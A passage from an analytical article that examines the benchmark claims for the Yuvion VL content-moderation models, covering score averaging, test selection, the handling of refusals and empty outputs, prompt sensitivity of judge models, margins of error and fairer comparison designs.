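Averaging the safety and business tiers also produces the team's other figure, 9.9 points. The 32B instruct model leads Qwen3-VL-32B, the model it started from, by 11.2 points in the safety tier and 8.6 in the business tier. Neither tier alone gives 9.9, so the team probably did average the two tiers. Averaging the leads over both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus also gives about 6.7, so it hardly matters which of the two the team used.

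Averaging the two tiers gives each safety set almost twice the weight of an in-house set, but this doesn't inflate the claimed lead over Qwen3.5-Plus, which would be 7.0 points if all 33 sets counted equally. This comparison leaves out the general tier, where the 32B instruct model is 5.4 points behind Qwen3.5-Plus.

### How the lead depends on the choice of tests

The Yuvion model's safety lead over Qwen3.5-Plus comes largely from HOD, a set of photos of harmful objects, on which it scores 98.9 and Qwen3.5-Plus scores 32.1. Averaged over the 12 sets, that gap adds 5.6 points to the difference between the models' averages, slightly more than the whole lead. The table shows how the averages change with the choice of sets.

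| Safety sets included | Yuvion VL-32B instruct | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 71.4 |
| Without HOD | 74.8 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Without HOD and MM-SafetyBench | 72.3 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Without those two and the logo set | 74.7 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Three public sets with no stated training use | 85.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 78.8 |
| Four shopping sets | 69.6 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.8 |

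HOD and MM-SafetyBench are worth removing because neither penalises over-blocking. Without them, the Yuvion model falls behind all three commercial models in the table. Most of that deficit comes from the logo set, where the Yuvion model scores 51.1 and Opus 4.6 scores 100.0. Removing the logo set as well puts the Yuvion model back in front by about a point. The logo set has no known flaw that would justify dropping it, but these comparisons show that the ranking depends on three of the 12 tests.

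Hateful Memes, LlavaGuard and UnsafeBench are the three sets with no stated training use, so they give the best evidence for the Yuvion model in this tier, although the team may have trained on their official training portions. The model leads Opus 4.6 by an average of 5 points across the three, despite trailing by 2.5 points on Hateful Memes. LlavaGuard is especially useful because its prompt includes a written policy, which gives every model the rules to apply. The Yuvion model scores 87.5 there, against 77.6 for Opus 4.6. The reasoning version averages 81.3 on the three sets, less than a point ahead of Opus 4.6.

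The lead on the business tests is broader, with the 32B instruct model beating Qwen3.5-Plus on 15 of the 21 sets and GPT-5.4 on 16. But more than half of the 7.9-point lead over Qwen3.5-Plus comes from three sets, which cover revised rules for Chinese text, "security audit" tasks and review categories. On the other 18 sets, the lead averages 4.1 points.

Including the two in-house tests that the team left out of the business average reduces the specialised model's lead over Qwen3.5-Plus from 7.9 points to 5.4. Its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks by about the same amount. The next table applies several such changes to the reconstructed headline result.

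| Version of the comparison with Qwen3.5-Plus | Safety lead | Business lead | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.5 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Two in-house tests restored | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| HOD and MM-SafetyBench removed | −3.8 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Both changes | −3.8 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Shopping sets counted as business tests | 15.8 | 4.2 | 10.0 |

A single figure that can reasonably be anywhere from 1 to 10 is of little use to a buyer. The separate results are more useful because they show that the 32B instruct model is ahead on public safety sets and most in-house tasks, but far behind on shopping knowledge.

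### Refusals, empty answers and missing images

Factors other than poor judgement may explain some of the rivals' scores. The most obvious gap is in the business tier, where the team left out Opus 4.6 because of "guardrail issues encountered during testing". The team doesn't say whether the model refused, whether Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, or how many items were affected. Opus could process at least some unsafe material, since the team ran it on all eight public safety sets.

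Opus might have scored very low if it had been included, but leaving it out means the business comparison lacks the strongest commercial model on both the shopping sets and the three sets with no stated training use. The team could have kept Opus in the table and reported how many times it refused.

Kimi K2.5 scored 0.0 on a multiple-choice test about sensitive people and 5.5 on a test of safety knowledge with images. *Yuvion VL* attributes these results to gaps in Chinese safety knowledge. That is hard to believe, because K2.5 scored 90.8 on political knowledge, slightly above the Yuvion model, and 70.0 on the text version of the safety knowledge test. Ignorance also wouldn't explain the zero, since a model guessing at random on 100 questions with four options each would have less than a one in a trillion chance of getting none right.

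K2.5's good results in the general tier show that it can process images. It may have refused to identify people in photos, or given answers that were empty or that the scoring program couldn't read. Its third very low score, 25.7, also came from a test with images. Without these three sets, K2.5's average would rise from 64.1 to 73.1, and the Yuvion model's lead over it would fall from almost 19 points to about 9.

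Output problems seem to have affected Alibaba's own models too. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 9.2 on reading text in images, while the instruct version scored 58.2. The reasoning version can presumably still read text, so the likely cause is a cut-off answer or extra text around it. The team removed this test from the average, but when K2.5 scored close to zero, they kept the tests and attributed the scores to the model's lack of knowledge. The same rule should apply to both models.

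Another problem is that GLM-5 may never have received the images. On the four in-house sets whose names mark them as text-only, it averages 75.0, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 74.2, but over all 21 sets it is 17 points behind. It scored 24.9, 22.7 and 16.1 on three multiple-choice tests, and random guessing among four options would give about 25. GLM-5 is also absent from the team's general, safety and AI-generated-image comparisons, perhaps because it couldn't take images. If so, its average of 58.7 doesn't measure how well it judges them.

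These possibilities call for different scoring.

| Cause of the missing or wrong answer | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| The model refuses to classify the item | Count it as a failure of the moderation system, and report the number of refusals separately |
| The provider's filter blocks the request | Do the same, but don't treat it as evidence of the model's judgement |
| The answer is right but in the wrong format | Correct the scoring program or allow one retry, then count remaining failures as errors |
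| The answer is empty or cut off | Raise the length limit and run the item again |
| The model can't receive images | Leave it out of the image tests |

How refusals are scored can decide a ranking. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a model answers 800 of them, getting 680 right. It refuses the other 200, of which 180 are unsafe. Counting refusals as errors gives a score of 68%, and leaving them out gives 85%. If a platform treats refusals as flags, the 180 unsafe items count as correct and the score is 86%. The model would rank below a rival with 80% only if refusals counted as errors.

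If a company needs to moderate pornography, a model's refusal to examine it is a defect. *Yuvion VL* makes a reasonable case that safety training can stop general models from handling material that moderators have to examine. But a buyer may only need different access terms or a different prompt, rather than a different model, and can't tell which without the refusal counts.

In their EviSafe evaluation, Li and Liu handled missing answers more openly. They excluded scenarios in which a required output had failed or was malformed, and reported how many of the 1,181 remained for each model: 1,056 for Opus 4.6, 1,032 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,180 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Readers can use these counts to work out how much the missing scenarios could affect the results. Opus chose the right level of caution in 41.5% of its scored scenarios, so its result for all 1,181 could be anywhere from 37% to 48%.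 Gemini's could be anywhere from 38% to 51%, so the missing scenarios could change the order of the two.

Li and Liu also allowed Gemini longer answers than most other models. The usual limit was 512 tokens (word fragments) for a normal answer and 900 for a structured report, but Gemini got 4,096 and 8,192. Its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit and would otherwise have left some answers empty, which could easily be mistaken for a failure of the model. *Yuvion VL* does not report length limits, the number of unreadable answers or any rule for retrying failed requests.

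### One wording per test

The comparison models ran zero-shot, while the Yuvion models had been trained on a wide range of moderation instructions, including paraphrased versions, and on the usual output formats, from one-word labels to structured records. A badly worded prompt is therefore likely to harm the comparison models' performance more.

The published prompts also give models very different amounts of help. The MM-SafetyBench prompt instructs the model to be a "strict" classifier and to look for text in the image, and it lists four conditions that make an item unsafe. The HOD prompt doesn't name the six kinds of object that count as harmful, and GPT-5.4 might do much better with a prompt that named them. Only EVADE-Bench has a score averaged over several prompt wordings. The 32B instruct model's average is 53.1, about the same as K2.5's.

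An experiment with text shows how much wording alone can change a classifier's judgements. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether six other models gave harmful answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. The judge received 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

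In some versions, Zhang told the judge to check each claim in an answer separately, and in others to give one overall assessment. Some versions described the judge as a safety expert, while others simply stated the task. Zhang worded each combination in three ways.

The judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, and most of this difference came from small changes in wording. Among the three versions of a single combination, the rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points, so the effect depends on the answers as well as the instructions.

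The models at the top and bottom of the ranking kept their places, but the middle was less stable. Zhang repeatedly drew random samples of the 400 requests, and in 84% of them, whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet ranked as safer depended on how the instructions were worded. Small gaps between models therefore mean little if they depend on one version of the instructions.

Copyright requests account for much of the problem. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, and their harmful rate varied by almost 40 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all. A test made up of clear cases should be much more stable than these overall figures suggest. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the wordings produce different results but not which one is right.

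Most results in the Yuvion safety tier don't need a judge, because a program compares the model's label with the correct one, which removes one source of error. But a judge is itself a classifier, and Zhang's experiment changed the wording while keeping the classifier and the items fixed. Wording could also affect how GPT-5.4 labels photos, though nobody has shown that the effect is as large with images.

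Li and Liu gave each image-text pair to the same model twice, once as a normal user request and once with instructions to report the risk. When the models had to report the risk, the share of correct decisions rose from 31.0% to 51.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision but fell from 27.6% to 15.2% for LLaVA-OneVision. The first prompt asks the model to respond and the second asks it to classify, so they differ in more than wording. A model can therefore rank much higher or lower depending on which role it is tested in.

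If a benchmark uses a judge model, its developers should check the judge's decisions against those of people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judge models become unreliable when the attacks, models or data differ from those used to validate them. Li and Liu's judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of natural decisions in a sample of 200. That is good agreement, but the judge's errors could still account for a gap of 2 or 3 points between models.

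A shared protocol avoids only some of these problems. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how large general models respond to the same tests. As far as the report shows, none of the models was specially trained for the comparison. On standard image-text benchmarks, GPT-5.2 had a safe rate of 92.1%, Qwen3-VL 83.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 82.5%.

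In the text-only tests, the team used a Qwen model to remove easy prompts from three benchmarks, then drew 100 of the remaining prompts from each. If "easy" meant that the Qwen model handled them safely, the remaining prompts would be unusually hard for other Qwen models, including Qwen3-VL. Another Qwen model then judged most of the answers. Using one developer's models for both steps isn't necessarily unfair, but repeating part of the test with a different filter and judge would show whether this affected the results.

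### Margins of error

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of items. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 items, the margin of error is 3.1 points either way for a score of 50% and 2.5 points for a score of 80%. With 100 items, as in some of Ma and colleagues' text tests, it is about 6 points for a score of 90%. On ALERT, one of those tests, GPT-5.2 scored 92% and Gemini 3 Pro 86%, a difference too small to show that GPT-5.2 is safer on such prompts.

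*Yuvion VL* reports no margins of error, but the formula gives rough ones if the scores behave like accuracy. On the 2,000-item Hateful Memes test, the 32B instruct model leads Qwen3.5-Plus by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance because the margin is about 2.5 points. It trails Opus 4.6 by 2.5 points, only just more than the margin of 2.4. On the 1,000 tweets of MMHS150K, it leads Opus by 7.3 points, well outside the margin of about 4.

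Testing both models on the same items allows a more precise comparison, because only the items on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 items right and model B gets 770. If the results are treated as independent, A leads by 3 points with a margin of error of 3.6, so the lead could be due to chance. But if A alone was right on 90 items and B alone on 60, the margin is only 2.4 points, and the lead probably isn't due to chance. This calculation requires item-by-item answers, which developers have but readers of *Yuvion VL* don't.

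The uncertainty in the specialised model's average lead depends more on the choice of tests than on the number of items. One way to estimate it is to treat the tests in a tier as a sample from all the tests the team might have used, and measure how much the lead varies between them. For the safety tier, the lead over Qwen3.5-Plus is 5.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17.5 points. The margin is this wide because HOD and the logo set pull the average far in opposite directions. For the business tier, the lead is 7.9 points, with a margin of about 5.

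The team didn't choose its tests at random, so these margins are only rough guides. Still, they suggest that the model's lead is fairly consistent across Alibaba's own tasks, while its lead on the safety tests could have been a deficit if the team had chosen another reasonable set.

### When an uneven comparison is useful

It can be reasonable to compare a small model trained for a task with a large one that wasn't. A platform may have to choose between running a model trained for its work and sending each post to a general commercial service. It may be unable to retrain the commercial model, or unwilling to send it private material. If the small model makes fewer mistakes and costs less to run, the platform doesn't need to know how the large one would have done after the same training.

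The developer has to describe the comparison accurately, as Zhang and colleagues do for Xuanwu, Hello Group's moderation model. They write in their abstract that Xuanwu outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a footnote to that sentence, they explain that they ran Gemini through its official service with default settings, zero-shot and without adapting it to the task, and that the comparison mainly shows the gains from fine-tuning for their business.

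Alibaba's headline lacks such a qualification, so "surpassing" GPT-5.4 sounds like a claim about which model is better at safety in general. It would be more accurate to say that a model trained on Alibaba's moderation data and parts of several public test datasets outscored commercial models given short instructions. That would still be useful to Alibaba and to companies with similar rules.

A test meant to help a buyer choose between the two models can fairly use the large model without further training, but not with a poor prompt. A company that paid for GPT-5.4 would tell it whether cigarettes and alcohol count as unsafe, and would probably add examples and revise the instructions after seeing the first mistakes. The company would therefore compare the small model with a commercial model set up this way.

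*Yuvion VL* lists GPT-5.4 at about 1.5 trillion parameters and Opus 4.6 at about 800 billion, without citing a source. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these sizes, so the figures are estimates. The abstract says the 8B model uses less than 2% of the parameters of larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus, but the share is just over 2% for Qwen3.5-Plus, which the tables list at 397 billion.

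Parameter counts are a poor guide to cost, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Price per 1,000 decisions and time per decision would be more useful to a buyer. Size doesn't guarantee a good guard model either, since a seven-billion-parameter guard came close to far larger general models on Omni-UBench.

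### Fairer designs

To separate the effect of training from the effect of size, a developer needs results for a small and a large model, each before and after the same safety training. The Yuvion results cover three of these four cases.

| Model | Safety training | Safety tier | Business tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B instruct | No | 65.7 | 74.2 |
| Yuvion VL-32B instruct | Yes | 76.9 | 82.8 |
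| Qwen3.5-Plus | No | 71.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

In the business tier, Qwen3.5-Plus scores less than a point higher than Qwen3-VL-32B, although it is about 12 times the size and differs in other ways too. Specialised training adds 8.6 points. Training on Alibaba's rules and formats seems to matter far more than size on these tasks, so a small model with that training can beat a larger general one. The missing row, Qwen3.5-Plus with the same training, would show whether the large model benefits as much. It might gain less, since the 32B Yuvion instruct model scores only 2 points higher than the 8B version in this tier. Alibaba is better placed than most to run this test because Qwen3.5-Plus is its own model.

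A developer often can't train a competitor's model, but it can easily give every model the same examples. The prompt could include the full policy and perhaps five labelled cases for each category, taken from the training data and never from the test. If the developer adjusts the wording for its own model, it should spend equal effort adjusting it for the others, using a separate set of items. Reporting results for three or four wordings would show how much the outcome depends on the wording.

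A further test would have both models judge items from another platform, using rules that neither had trained on. If the specialised model still won, its training would have taught it something general about moderation. If it lost, it might still be the best choice for Alibaba, but another company would have less reason to buy it. The team has taken a step in this direction by testing revised rules, on which the 32B instruct model did well with text but poorly with images.

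Detection rates are easier to compare when models flag the same share of safe items. For models that give a probability, the developer can set each model's threshold to flag, for example, 1% of safe items, then compare how many unsafe items each model catches. For models that give one-word labels, the developer can approximate this by trying stricter and more lenient instructions and plotting the rates of false alarms and missed violations for each. A model that catches more unsafe items at every false-alarm rate is clearly better at the task. If the models' curves cross, the choice depends on how harmful a wrongly removed post is compared with a missed violation.

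The developer should set the rules for refusals, unreadable answers and retries before seeing any scores. Otherwise it may be tempted to look for technical faults only when its own model does badly. The results table could include the number of items, the share each model answered, the accuracy on those answers, the accuracy with refusals counted as errors, and the margin of error. For commercial models, it should also give the exact version and test date, because a provider can change or replace a model while keeping much the same name.
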